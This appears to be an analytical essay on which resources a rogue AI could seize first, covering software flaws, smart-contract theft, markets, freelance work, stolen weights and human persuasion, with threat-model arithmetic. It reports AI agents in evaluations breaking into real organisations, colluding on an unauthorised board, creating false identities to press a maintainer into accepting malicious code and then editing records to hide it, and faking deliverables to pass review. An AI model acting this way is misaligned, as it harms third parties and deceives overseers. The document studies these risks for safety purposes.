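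AI could write more of the patches. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, now lets paying customers install AI-written security patches before its engineers have finished testing them. This shortens the wait, but an untested patch may break something or only partly fix the flaw, so a hospital might reasonably prefer to wait. Models might eventually do more good by catching flaws before release, which would lower a and make those patches unnecessary. Anthropic expects this in the long run, and regards the present, when flaws are found quickly and fixed slowly, as the risky period.

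Far more vulnerabilities were recorded in the first half of 2026 than before, but the number that attackers exploited wasn't growing, according to VulnCheck figures that Garrity discussed in an August interview (Open Source Security, 2026). Garrity takes this as a sign of hype. It could also mean that criminals already had more flaws than they could use, in which case defenders would have to remove a great many before criminals were affected. A rogue AI with thousands of copies might be less short of labour and use up the supply faster.

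### Old flaws and neglected machines

An intruder often doesn't need a zero-day. The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2026) describes an operation that targeted more than 1.4 million web domains through 27 catalogued flaws in plug-ins for WordPress, a program for building websites. That is about 52,000 domains per flaw. Not every attempt succeeded, but the ratio shows why the number of flaws is a poor measure of free energy. An old flaw in a popular plug-in may open thousands of machines, which makes it more useful to an intruder than a zero-day in a program that nobody runs.

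Patches can even help intruders, because comparing the old program with the new one reveals the flaw. Help Net Security reports that Google's security teams have found at least one operation that no longer needs a human to turn a newly released patch into a working attack. Owners who used to take a month to install updates may have to do it in a day. Even that is too late for some flaws. Suspected Chinese spies exploited a zero-day in VMware vCenter, which companies use to manage their servers, for more than two months before a fix came out.

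Some machines no longer receive updates. For them, r is zero, known flaws accumulate, and the only lasting fix is to remove them. The firewall maker SonicWall has told customers to replace one of its older generations of devices immediately, and the head of Deutsche Telekom's connected-device business has warned about forgotten devices in a field where equipment may run for 20 years.

### One weak system in a hundred

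Suppose a company has 100 systems and an intruder has an independent 5% chance of getting into each. The chance that at least one falls is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

If the company cuts the chance to 1% per system, the figure is still 63.4%. To get the figure down to 5%, the company would have to cut the chance per system to about 1 in 2,000. This lends some support to the worry, raised in the comments on Christiano's original post, that an intelligent attacker will go for the weakest point.

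An AI that needs only one foothold, perhaps to steal one file, depends on the chance of at least one entry and has lost little. But for an AI that collects machines to run copies of itself, the expected number of systems it breaks into matters more, and that drops from five to one. In the growth formula used earlier, this is a large cut in b, the number of new units that each unit brings in, and could turn growth into decline.

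The calculation also assumes independence, which fails when systems share software. If all 100 run the same program, and there is a 5% chance that the intruder has a way into it, then the chance that at least one is compromised is 5% instead of 99.4%, but if one is compromised, they all are. The expected number is five in both cases. A growing rogue AI might like a steady supply of small gains, but shared software gives it a small chance of a large gain all at once. Help Net Security describes an attack of this kind on Optimizely, whose software runs experiments on its customers' websites. By breaking into that one platform, the attacker planted malicious code on the sites of 178 organisations, including the BBC, CNN and Zoom.

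An intruder may also have to pass more than one barrier to take over a system. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) says that attackers have the advantage of needing only one success, but also that defenders benefit because an attacker must penetrate every defence. Both can be true because an attacker can choose among many systems but may face several barriers within each. Suppose each of the 100 systems has two independent barriers, and the intruder has a 5% chance of passing each one. The chance that at least one system falls completely is then 22%, compared with 63.4% if each system had a single barrier that the intruder had a 1% chance of passing. With three of the 5% barriers per system, it is 1.2%.

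Extra barriers are therefore a good defense against an AI that can make enormous numbers of attempts. Each additional barrier that an attempt has a 5% chance of passing roughly cancels a twentyfold increase in attempts. This assumes that both the barriers and the attempts are independent. However, an administrator's password may open all three barriers, and an AI that learns from each failure will succeed more often than calculated.

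### The break-ins of July 2026

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. METR, which investigated independently, reported in August that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

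METR judged that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, to help them with a task, rather than to steal the answers. The episode is good evidence that agents can break into a real company, that large numbers of them will cooperate to do so, and that they will take what isn't theirs for a fairly petty goal. It isn't evidence that they wanted money, computing power or freedom from OpenAI.

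On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security evaluations, in incidents going back to April. Code from one model, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Since these were hacking tests, the models were probably trying to complete the exercise, in which case the failure lay partly in the set-up.

The agents in both cases were seeking scores rather than free energy, but that may not be very reassuring. They were already running on computing power that their developers paid for, so they had little reason to steal more. An agent with a task too big for its chips would have more reason to. Evaluators could test this by setting such a task in a sealed simulation, leaving some weakly guarded servers within reach, and seeing whether the agents ask for more computing power or take it.

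## Exploitable markets and unfilled jobs

A rogue AI would need money for any computing power it couldn't steal. Besides committing fraud, it could trade mispriced assets, empty badly written financial programs on blockchains, or do paid work for less than anyone else charges. Earlier AI systems could do all of this first. Their trading would push prices closer to the assets' real value, their thefts would leave nothing to take from the programs they emptied, and their competition for work would lower the pay a rogue AI could ask for.

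### Why some prices stay wrong

The economists Grossman and Stiglitz argued in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that traders have to leave some free energy in a market, whereas Yudkowsky pictures them taking all of it. Finding out what an asset is worth takes effort. If prices already reflected everything that anyone could find out, that effort would earn nothing, so nobody would make it and the information would never get into the prices.

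Their model has a safe asset and a risky one. Traders can pay a cost c to learn part of the risky asset's return in advance. Those who pay buy when the asset is cheap and sell when it is expensive, which moves the price towards what they know. The other traders can then infer some of the information from the price without paying. As more traders pay, paying becomes less worthwhile, because the price reveals more and because there are fewer uninformed traders for each informed one to profit from. The number of informed traders settles where they are no better off, after paying c, than the uninformed traders.

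The price reveals only part of what informed traders know, because random changes in the supply of the asset also move it. An uninformed trader who sees the price rise can't tell whether somebody has good news or less of the asset is for sale. Without this noise, the market could never reach an equilibrium. The price would reveal everything informed traders know, so nobody would pay for information, but then the price would contain none and information would be worth paying for again.

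In the case that Grossman and Stiglitz solve exactly, the share of the knowable variation that the price fails to reflect is

(e^(2ac) − 1)/n

where a measures how much traders dislike risk and n is the variance of the knowable part of the return divided by the variance of the unknowable part. If ac is 0.05 and n is 1, the price misses about 10.5%. Halving the cost of research cuts this to 5.1%. The amount of noise isn't in the formula, because a noisier market attracts just enough extra informed traders to cancel the effect.

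So aligned AI systems that made research cheaper would make prices more accurate, but they could never remove every error. This is less of a problem for Christiano's proposal than it sounds, because once the market has settled, the remaining errors are worth only about what it costs to find them. A trader with ordinary costs would therefore gain little by looking for them. A rogue AI could still exploit them if it could do the research much more cheaply than the AI systems already trading, or learn things those systems can't learn at any price.

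Correcting share prices is also profitable, so hedge funds would gladly use AI systems to do it even if they weren't concerned about AI takeover, whereas repairing open-source software needs someone to fund it.

### How much one trader can take

A trader's own purchases move the price, an effect known as *price impact*. Suppose an AI works out that a share selling for $10 is worth $11. These figures, like the others in this example, are invented. If the AI could buy a million shares at $10, it would make $1 million. But suppose that every 1,000 shares it buys raise the price by a cent. Let G be the initial gap between value and price, k the rise in price per share bought, and q the number of shares the AI buys, one after another. Then

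profit = Gq − kq²/2

The AI profits most by buying 100,000 shares, which raises the price to $11 and earns it $50,000. If it bought 200,000, it would pay $11 on average and make nothing. Extra copies of the AI wouldn't help, since they would be bidding for the same shares. The calculation also assumes the AI can wait for the share's value to become public. If it had to sell earlier, its sales would push the price back down.

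The largest possible profit is G²/2k, so an earlier trader who closed half the gap would leave only a quarter of the profit, or $12,500. Cheaper research makes smaller gaps worth closing. If it costs $2,000 to find an error in this share, a gap of less than 20 cents isn't worth looking for. If aligned systems can do the research for $20, they can profitably close gaps down to 2 cents. A rogue AI that did its research for nothing could then make at most $20 from each error they left. It would need at least 2,500 such errors to match the original $50,000, which would rent about 34 H100s for a month at the $2 an hour assumed earlier. This limit applies only to errors that the aligned systems can recognise.

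### Contracts that anyone can empty

A *smart contract* is a program on a blockchain, a shared public record of who owns what. The contract can hold money and pay it out according to fixed rules. Outsiders can often read the code, and no employee checks the payments, so a mistake in the code may let a stranger withdraw other people's money. In November 2025 an attacker took more than $120 million in this way from users of Balancer, an application for trading cryptocurrencies.

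Most software flaws are hard to price, but researchers can price flaws in blockchain contracts by letting an AI steal from a copy of the blockchain and adding up what it takes. Xiao, Killian and colleagues did this with Anthropic in a study published in December 2025. They collected 405 contracts that real attackers had robbed between 2020 and 2025 and gave ten AI models up to an hour per attempt. A model might have read about a famous robbery in its training data, so they separately counted the robberies that happened after that data ended. They also tested two models on 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) followed up in May with *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, which used contracts whose robberies had come to light since the start of the year.

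| Contracts | Number tested | Number robbed in simulation | Simulated takings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbed in 2020–2025 | 405 | 207 | $550.1 million |
| Robbed after the models' training data ended | 34 | 19 | $4.6 million |
| Newly deployed, no known flaws | 2,849 | 2 | $3,694 |
| Reported robbed since January 2026 | 12 | 12 | $35 million |

The rows with large sums include only contracts that a thief had already found worth robbing. They show what AI systems could have taken if they had arrived first, which is useful for judging the systems' ability but of little use for estimating how much money is still available. Two contracts account for 92% of the $4.6 million, leaving about $370,000 for the other 17.

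Ability affects the size of a theft as well as its chance of success. GPT-5 took $1.12 million from one of the two big targets, while Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million from the same target by going after every pool of money that the flaw exposed. In the follow-up, Mythos Preview was the only model to rob all 12 contracts, and it took about 75% more than the next best model. Xiao and colleagues had estimated that simulated takings were doubling every 1.3 months and expected the growth to level off eventually. Cheng and colleagues found a doubling time of 0.7 months for Anthropic's models since Opus 4.5. The $35 million isn't comparable with the earlier $4.6 million, though, because the 2026 contracts held much more money, nearly $3 million each.

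The test on new contracts comes closest to measuring the free energy itself. GPT-5 found two flaws worth a total of $3,694, and its developer charged $3,476 for the search, leaving a profit of $218. On average, each contract yielded about $1.30 and cost $1.22 to search. An AI of that ability paying the normal price therefore had almost nothing to gain.

The close match between gains and costs could easily be luck, since it rests on only two flaws, so it is weak evidence of Grossman and Stiglitz's equilibrium, in which gains only just cover the cost of research. If GPT-5 had missed the larger flaw, the search would have lost about $2,300. The search was also limited to contracts deployed on one blockchain within six months. Of those 9.4 million, it covered only the ones that met several conditions, including publicly verified code and at least $1,000 available for trading. Older contracts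 and other blockchains may hold more to exploit.

A rogue AI could also search more cheaply. If it ran on stolen chips, it would pay the model's developer nothing, although $3,694 would rent only about two and a half H100s for a month. Xiao and colleagues searched every contract on their list, while an attacker might skip the unpromising ones. They also found that the median number of tokens (the fragments of text that developers charge for) needed for a successful theft had fallen by 70% over four generations of Claude models. At 30% of the original cost, the same two flaws would yield a profit of about $2,650, but only if competitors didn't have the cheaper models too.

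Four days after the AI found one of the flaws, a competing attacker independently used it to take about $1,000. The other flaw would have brought a thief nearly $19,000 in June 2025 but only about $2,500 by October. The market for the tokens had become much thinner by then, so selling the stolen tokens would have pushed their price down more.

The researchers could not reach an owner for either flaw. While they were arranging to rescue the money exposed by the second, an anonymous volunteer withdrew it and returned it to the people it belonged to, which removed the opportunity without a patch. This is a small, successful example of Christiano's worst case, in which well-meaning systems break in before anyone else does. An AI company might hesitate to do the same on a large scale, because outsiders cannot tell a rescue from a theft until the money is returned.

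Bots already compete for lawful gains on blockchains. If a token costs more on one exchange than on another, a program can buy it at the lower price and sell it at the higher one, which is called *arbitrage*. Small arbitrage opportunities are common enough that Xiao and colleagues set a minimum profit so that their agents couldn't pass the test with tiny trades. Where traders can pay to have their transactions processed first, two equally fast bots competing for a $100 gain may each bid most of it to go first. On a prediction market, fees and limits on bets can make a price gap worthless to everyone, as with Yudkowsky's Clinton shares. A rogue AI that was only as fast as the existing bots would earn little this way.

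The follow-up did not repeat the search on new contracts, so it is unclear how many flaws Mythos Preview would have found among the 2,849. Mozilla's experience with Firefox suggests it could have found considerably more than two.

### Jobs as a resource

A job is loose when a client pays much more for the work than an AI would spend to do it. Suppose a client pays $600 for a project that costs an AI $100 in computing power. A rogue AI could make a $500 profit and rent more chips with it. If other AI systems offer to do the same project for $110, the rogue AI can make at most $10. Aligned systems can therefore use up this kind of free energy without filling every job, as long as they are available at a price close to their costs. Systems that aren't aligned can do the same, provided that their developers keep control of the profits.

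Even under perfect competition, a rogue AI could make money from stolen chips because it pays no rent on them. Suppose competition has driven pay down until the work done on a chip earns exactly the chip's rent. Each stolen chip then earns enough to rent one more chip every month, but the rented chips only cover their own rent. The AI's fleet therefore grows by the same number of chips each month instead of growing exponentially, and it stops growing once the owners recover the stolen chips.

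In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano writes that AI systems have huge structural advantages, such as speed and low cost, which should let them transform the world well before they understand most of it better than people do. If so, cheap and fairly harmless systems would fill many jobs before a dangerous one could take them.

New jobs will keep appearing, however. *Work at the Frontier*, which OpenAI published with the freelance marketplace Upwork in November 2026, reports that demand for freelance work is shifting as AI use grows, and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and take more hours. Both companies have an interest in this conclusion, since one sells AI and the other earns its income from freelance work. Still, a technology that changes so much work will probably create new kinds of it, and each new kind may pay well until enough competitors learn to do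 it.

### What AI agents could earn

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether AI systems can do paid work alone. It tests AI agents on 240 projects that professionals had completed, including architectural plans, video games and data analysis. The projects had a total price of $143,991 and a median price of $200. Each agent receives the client's instructions and files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on six of the projects (2.5%).

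By July 2026 the figure was about 16%, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Part of the increase came from giving the agents a full computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised drafts as a demanding client might.

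Fable 5 might have made a modest profit or a modest loss, and either would be a poor basis for explosive growth. If the projects it completed were of average value, clients would have paid about $22,800 for them, so it would have broken even by spending an average of $95 per project, counting failures. The researchers allowed it to spend up to $150 per project, or $36,000 in all, but they chose that cap so that most projects would finish below it.

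A rogue AI could do better by choosing its jobs. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that AI models' early successes were concentrated in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. The Center for AI Safety also found that projects that took people longer were no harder for the models. A model took minutes to do some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but it could not transcribe music. The most exploitable jobs are those that a model can do quickly but clients still price by the hours a person would need.

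Mazeika and colleagues propose a measure called *autoflation*, the percentage by which the total cost of the projects would fall if clients used the cheapest worker, human or AI, able to do each one. Even if Fable 5 had worked for free, autoflation would be only about 16%, again assuming that the projects it completed successfully were of average value. The other 84% of the money was for projects that Fable 5 couldn't do, and that a rogue AI of similar ability probably couldn't do either.

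Some clients might pay for bad work. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 was supposed to provide a picture of its own 3D model of a bathroom. The model was malformed, and GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture instead. Human evaluators noticed when they opened the 3D model. The Center for AI Safety also tried an AI evaluator, which accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. If clients let AI systems approve work, then until customers complained, an unscrupulous agent could earn almost three times what its acceptable work would bring in.

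The projects exclude work that involves talking to clients, so the index doesn't test whether an AI can find customers, agree on terms or handle complaints. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that such tests use well-defined and fairly self-contained tasks, and that high scores wouldn't mean AI could take over whole professions. This is less reassuring about a rogue AI than about human employment, because a rogue AI can earn the money to rent chips from self-contained projects, without taking over a whole profession.

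Results are similar for office work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average in October. In February, one of the staff had tried to automate his own job, and AI failed every task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) later tested six models, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. An AI that scores 65% can't earn 65% of a salary, because somebody has to find and repair the other 35%. But progress has been quick, and the income available to an AI may jump when its work becomes good enough to accept without repairs.

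### An escaped model as an asset

An escaped AI might have intellectual property to sell that is worth much more than its labour. Xu and Shulman (2021), in *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, imagine that a company called Alpha spends $1 trillion to train Alice, an AI with general abilities at least comparable to a person's. Alice then copies itself onto the internet. Alpha may have between a hundred and a million times as many resources as Alice, so it isn't obvious how Alice could catch up.

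They compare Alice to an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million. If the employee's money doubled every year relative to the fund's, catching up would take 13 years. A commenter pointed out that it would take nearly two centuries with more ordinary returns of 10% a year against the fund's 5%. But if the employee knows the fund's secret trading strategies, those might be worth closer to 10% of the fund than to the 0.01% the employee holds in cash. Similarly, Alice has its own weights, which account for much of Alpha's value, and it could sell them to a rival company, Beta.

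To estimate the price, Xu and Shulman suppose that a monopoly on Alice would be worth one to three times the cost of training, that competition would halve the available profits, and that Beta would win 10% to 50% of the market. These assumptions make the weights worth $50 billion to $750 billion to Beta. Xu and Shulman give $1.5 trillion as the upper figure, which seems to leave out the halving. Even $50 billion would be enough to rent nearly 3 million H100s for a year at $2 an hour, if that many were available.

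The result depends heavily on the assumption about competition. Ben Pace, another commenter, objected that two sellers can cut profits by far more than half, because each can undercut the other until the price reaches the cost of production. Xu agreed that in theory perfect competition would drive the price down to the cost of serving one more customer, which is very low for software. He had looked briefly for data on what happens in practice and found none. If Alpha and Beta sold exactly the same model and had plenty of chips, Beta might make almost nothing from the weights and so would pay almost nothing for them.

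Beta would also have to worry that Alice could soon sell the same weights to a third company, since any promise not to would be hard to enforce. A shortage of chips would keep the price of AI services up, because no seller could serve everyone. But then much of the profit would go to whoever owned the chips, and Beta could do without Alice's weights more easily than without chips.

Similar models from other developers would lower the price further. Xu and Shulman quote Christiano's argument that if someone can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone else to raise half as much six months earlier and train one that could merely transform it. They infer that a developer might earn three times its investment but not thirty times. They use this to show that the market for such models would be enormous, which makes Alice's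 weights valuable, but the argument also implies that Alice would have close competitors, which lowers that value. Openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones, at least in cybersecurity, and a buyer who can get a similar model for free by waiting won't pay a trillion dollars today.

Unlike the others, this asset is already Alice's when Alice escapes, so nobody else can take it first. Earlier AI systems can only make it less valuable, by being cheap to use and nearly as good as Alice.

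Beta might be unwise to buy a copy of Alice in any case. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also commented on the post, suggested that the copy still inside Alpha might refuse to cooperate or quietly undermine the company's plans, and that perhaps no amount of money could fix this. Beta would face the same problem with its own copy. Alice could gain more than the payment from a sale, because Beta would then be running a copy of Alice on its own chips.

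### Doing business without a legal identity

Alice would find it hard to collect the money. An AI can't ordinarily sign a contract in its own name, open a bank account or sue a customer who refuses to pay. Beta could test the weights, keep a copy and pay nothing. A freelance client could likewise keep the work without paying, though for a smaller sum, and a marketplace might ask for a passport before allowing the AI to take jobs. Stealing from a smart contract avoids these difficulties because the stolen money arrives as cryptocurrency, though the AI still has to find someone who will exchange it for chips.

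The usual way around this is to use a human partner or a company registered in a person's name. A partner can pass identity checks and sue on the AI's behalf, but can also disappear with the money, and the AI could not take them to court. The AI might accept a small share of the profits in return for the partner's help, which would slow its growth.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and bring some kinds of lawsuit, which corporations already have. It argues that small, repeated exchanges would give people and AI systems more to gain from trade than from conflict. These rights would make it easier for a misaligned AI to earn money, which would increase the supply of loose resources. They would also give it property to lose, which raises L in the formula for expected gain and makes theft less attractive. Whether the rights are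 worth granting depends on how much the AI could do with lawful profits, since an AI that could fund a takeover with those profits would have little reason to steal.

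## Persuadable people

A rogue AI that can't open a bank account can ask someone to let it use theirs. People could also supply money, credentials, physical labour, legal cover and political support, but what they would have to believe, and for how long, varies.

| What people supply | What they have to believe | How many people | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | That an investment, a debt or a friendship is real | One rich victim or many poorer ones | Minutes to months |
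| Credentials | That a request for a password or an approval is genuine | Often one | Minutes |
| Physical labour | That the job is ordinary and somebody will pay for it | A few | Hours or days |
| Legal cover | That the business is lawful, or worth the risk | One | Years |
| Political support | That the AI, or a policy that helps it, deserves support | Thousands or millions | At least until the decision |

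Legal cover is probably the hardest resource to get by deception. A partner who fronts a company for years sees its accounts, opens letters from the tax office and has time to become suspicious, so an AI might prefer a partner who knows what it is and doesn't mind. Credentials are much easier to get this way, because one tired employee who believes a false message for two minutes may give an intruder access that lasts for weeks. Physical labour may not require any deception. A technician who installs a server in a rented room only needs to expect payment, and the AI may actually pay him.

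Only political support requires changing the minds of large numbers of people, and that is also what most experiments on AI persuasion have measured.

### Changing opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked to 19 AI models about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of about nine minutes with a model that argued for it. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and Grok-3 by 9.1.

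Training affected persuasiveness more than size did. The researchers predicted that ten times the computing power would add 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o, apparently of the same size, differed by 3.5. They also trained a model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies. With its help, the small Llama 3.1 8B went from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with an older GPT-4o. GLM-5.2 installed the same Llama model on household devices in Anthropic's replication test, so a rogue AI could run a persuasive model without a data centre.

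Stealing personal data about its targets might not make a misaligned AI much more persuasive. Telling the models about the person they were talking to increased persuasion by less than half a point on average. Information about the issue helped more, and each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of persuasion. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

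These results don't say whether a model is better than a skilled person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this in work that first appeared in June 2026, mostly by researchers at Oxford and Britain's AI Security Institute. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations, without knowing whether their partner was a human or an AI. The AI systems changed political opinions by more than every group of human persuaders did:

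| Human persuaders | AI's advantage in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 8.2 |
| The best tenth or so from a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the issues themselves, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Among people who had initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. Forty-three of the debaters then spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place. They improved by about one point, which could easily be due to chance.

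The AI did lose its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to similar speeds and lengths. It normally answered in under a second with nearly 300 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54. With these limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

This matters for an AI that has only weak hardware. The 15 TV boxes in Anthropic's experiment together produced a word every three or four seconds, so a 300-word reply would take 15 to 20 minutes. An AI on such devices might be slower than a good human debater and no more persuasive. A persuader as good as a champion debater could still do harm, but the AI would need better chips to get the full advantage.

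The effects also fade. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. A follow-up to the comparison with experts found that after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. An AI that wanted to win a vote would have to reach people shortly before it or keep talking to them.

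### From an opinion to an action

A rogue AI can't get resources such as rented chips just by changing people's opinions; it needs someone to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, gave 14,779 British adults the chance to sign real petitions, which meant going to another website and entering their names and email addresses. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

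The models and strategies that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. Giving people a lot of information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get signatures. The AI also changed opinions mainly among people who didn't yet support the cause, but got extra signatures mainly from people who already did. A rogue AI might therefore find more helpers by looking for sympathisers than by trying to persuade opponents.

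The effect was weaker when participants were asked to make an effort. They could raise money for the organisation behind the petition by clicking up to 100 times, and those who had talked to a persuasive AI made only 2.3 more clicks on average. Excluding one petition about child poverty made the difference statistically insignificant.

One test in the comparison with experts let participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6p per person and the AI by 21.3p. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on whether people gave from a new bonus.

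These experiments are good evidence that AI can get many people to do something cheap and respectable, such as giving part of a windfall to a famous charity. They can't show how many people would do something expensive, such as sending their savings to a stranger, or something secret or illegal.

### Trust and attachment

Scammers often spend weeks gaining someone's trust before asking for money. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) imitated the trust-building stage of such a scam. For seven days, participants texted two partners they thought were people. One was an AI agent that made typing mistakes, paused before replying and had instructions to deny being an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

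The AI persuaded 46% of the participants, and the humans persuaded 18%. Participants also said they trusted the AI more, and they sent it most of their messages. But only 22 people completed the study, so the percentages represent about ten people and four people. The AI and the humans also recommended different apps, and the humans were university staff with six hours of training, not experienced scammers. The result suggests that an AI can do this part of a scam well, but it doesn't show that an AI is two and a half times as good at it as a criminal.

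Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 insiders from scam organisations, most of them trafficking victims forced to work there. In one division, 87% of the staff found targets and built trust before senior specialists took over to extract the money. Interviewees in the later part of the study all reported using ChatGPT in their daily work, but forced labour was still cheaper than paying an AI company to automate the conversations. A rogue AI running on stolen chips wouldn't have to pay an AI company, but it would still need to do the specialists' work.

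One participant described the AI partner's company as "almost addictive", but believed the partner was a person. Some people become attached to a system they know is an AI, and act for it. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. He said LaMDA had asked for a lawyer, and he invited one to his home to talk to it. Google dismissed him that July, saying he had broken its confidentiality rules. In August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, users who missed the older model protested, and OpenAI brought it back for paying customers within days.

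The GPT-4o users may have been acting mostly for themselves, as customers who had lost something they liked. Lemoine more clearly acted for the AI, since he tried to get legal help for a chatbot and ended up losing his job. We have no good reason to think that either model was pursuing a plan of its own. We can't estimate from one engineer and a consumer protest how many people would help an AI that had such a plan, but it might need only one person for legal cover.

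### How much trust criminals already exploit

Fraud losses give a minimum for how much money people will hand over when deceived. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) reports that people who complained to the FBI about online crime in 2025 had lost $20.9 billion, 26% more than the year before. Of that, $17.7 billion was lost to fraud, enough to rent about a million H100s for a year at the $2 an hour assumed earlier.

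According to IC3, the FBI's centre for internet crime complaints, victims lost $8.6 billion to investment scams, $929 million to romance and confidence scams and $798 million to people posing as government officials. They lost $3 billion to business email fraud, on which METR based its estimate of what rogue AIs could earn.

The FTC, the American consumer protection agency, received 3 million fraud reports in 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion. Some of its reports come from other government agencies, so adding its total to the FBI's could count some losses twice. Many victims never report the fraud. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* mentions an FTC estimate that consumers' true losses in 2024 could have been as high as $195.9 billion, about 16 times the losses reported for that year.

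A rogue AI would have to compete with criminals for this money or find people they had missed. But the totals reflect what swindlers, most of them human, could steal. Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $893 million, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. That is about 4% of the FBI's total, though victims often can't know whether an AI wrote the messages that fooled them.

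### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to exploit the trust of people who review software. *Incident Report* (2026), which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) released in August, describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. The institute had given the agents internet access and turned off filters against misuse. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

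In the most serious case, an agent based on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent files to people, hoping that they or their AI coding tools would run them. One recipient suspected the code was malicious and opened it in an isolated environment.

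The agent was trying to finish its exercise, and AISI isn't certain when the agent understood that the people were real. In some runs, a faulty prompt led it to believe that it could solve the task only by going beyond the intended limits. Nobody had told it to deceive people or forbidden it to do so.

The refusal shows that a person can defeat a persuasive AI without recognising it as one. The maintainer only had to judge whether the code was acceptable, not who was behind the accounts. A pensioner whose new friend recommends an investment has no equally good way to check the investment, so the same defence may not work against scams.

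It is also only one refusal, and an agent can try many maintainers, just as an intruder can try many systems. But every failed attempt leaves evidence, and in this case unusual network traffic led AISI to stop the exercise within about an hour of the alert. AISI describes the margin in several cases as narrow and "resting on human vigilance", and busy volunteers may not always be vigilant.

### Can anyone use up persuadability?

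Christiano's proposal requires a resource that somebody can take first or remove, and money fits this fairly well. The FTC says that when impostors persuade people to move money to "protect" it, the losses are "often limited only by their available funds". Once a thief has emptied an account, a later thief finds nothing in it until the owner earns or borrows more.

Fraud victims may remain trusting after the theft. Some fraudsters pose as lawyers or officials and offer to recover what earlier fraudsters took. ASIS International reports more than 10,500 complaints about these recovery scams in 2025, with estimated losses of $1.4 billion. That is about $133,000 per complaint, if the figure doesn't include money lost in the original scam. The first fraud made the victims easier to find and gave the second fraudster a pretext for contacting them.

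Attention is limited too. The conversations in the comparison with experts typically lasted 14 minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that it would be hard to get that much of people's attention outside a paid survey. If people spend their evenings talking to an AI assistant they trust, a rogue AI will have a harder time starting a conversation with them. But an impostor that imitates the assistant might fool them more easily, because they are used to trusting it.

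Opinions fit the idea of free energy worst, because a persuaded person can always change their mind, whereas a filled job is no longer vacant. If an aligned AI persuaded someone of something today, a misaligned AI could argue the opposite tomorrow. If it waited ten months, only about a seventh of the original effect might remain.

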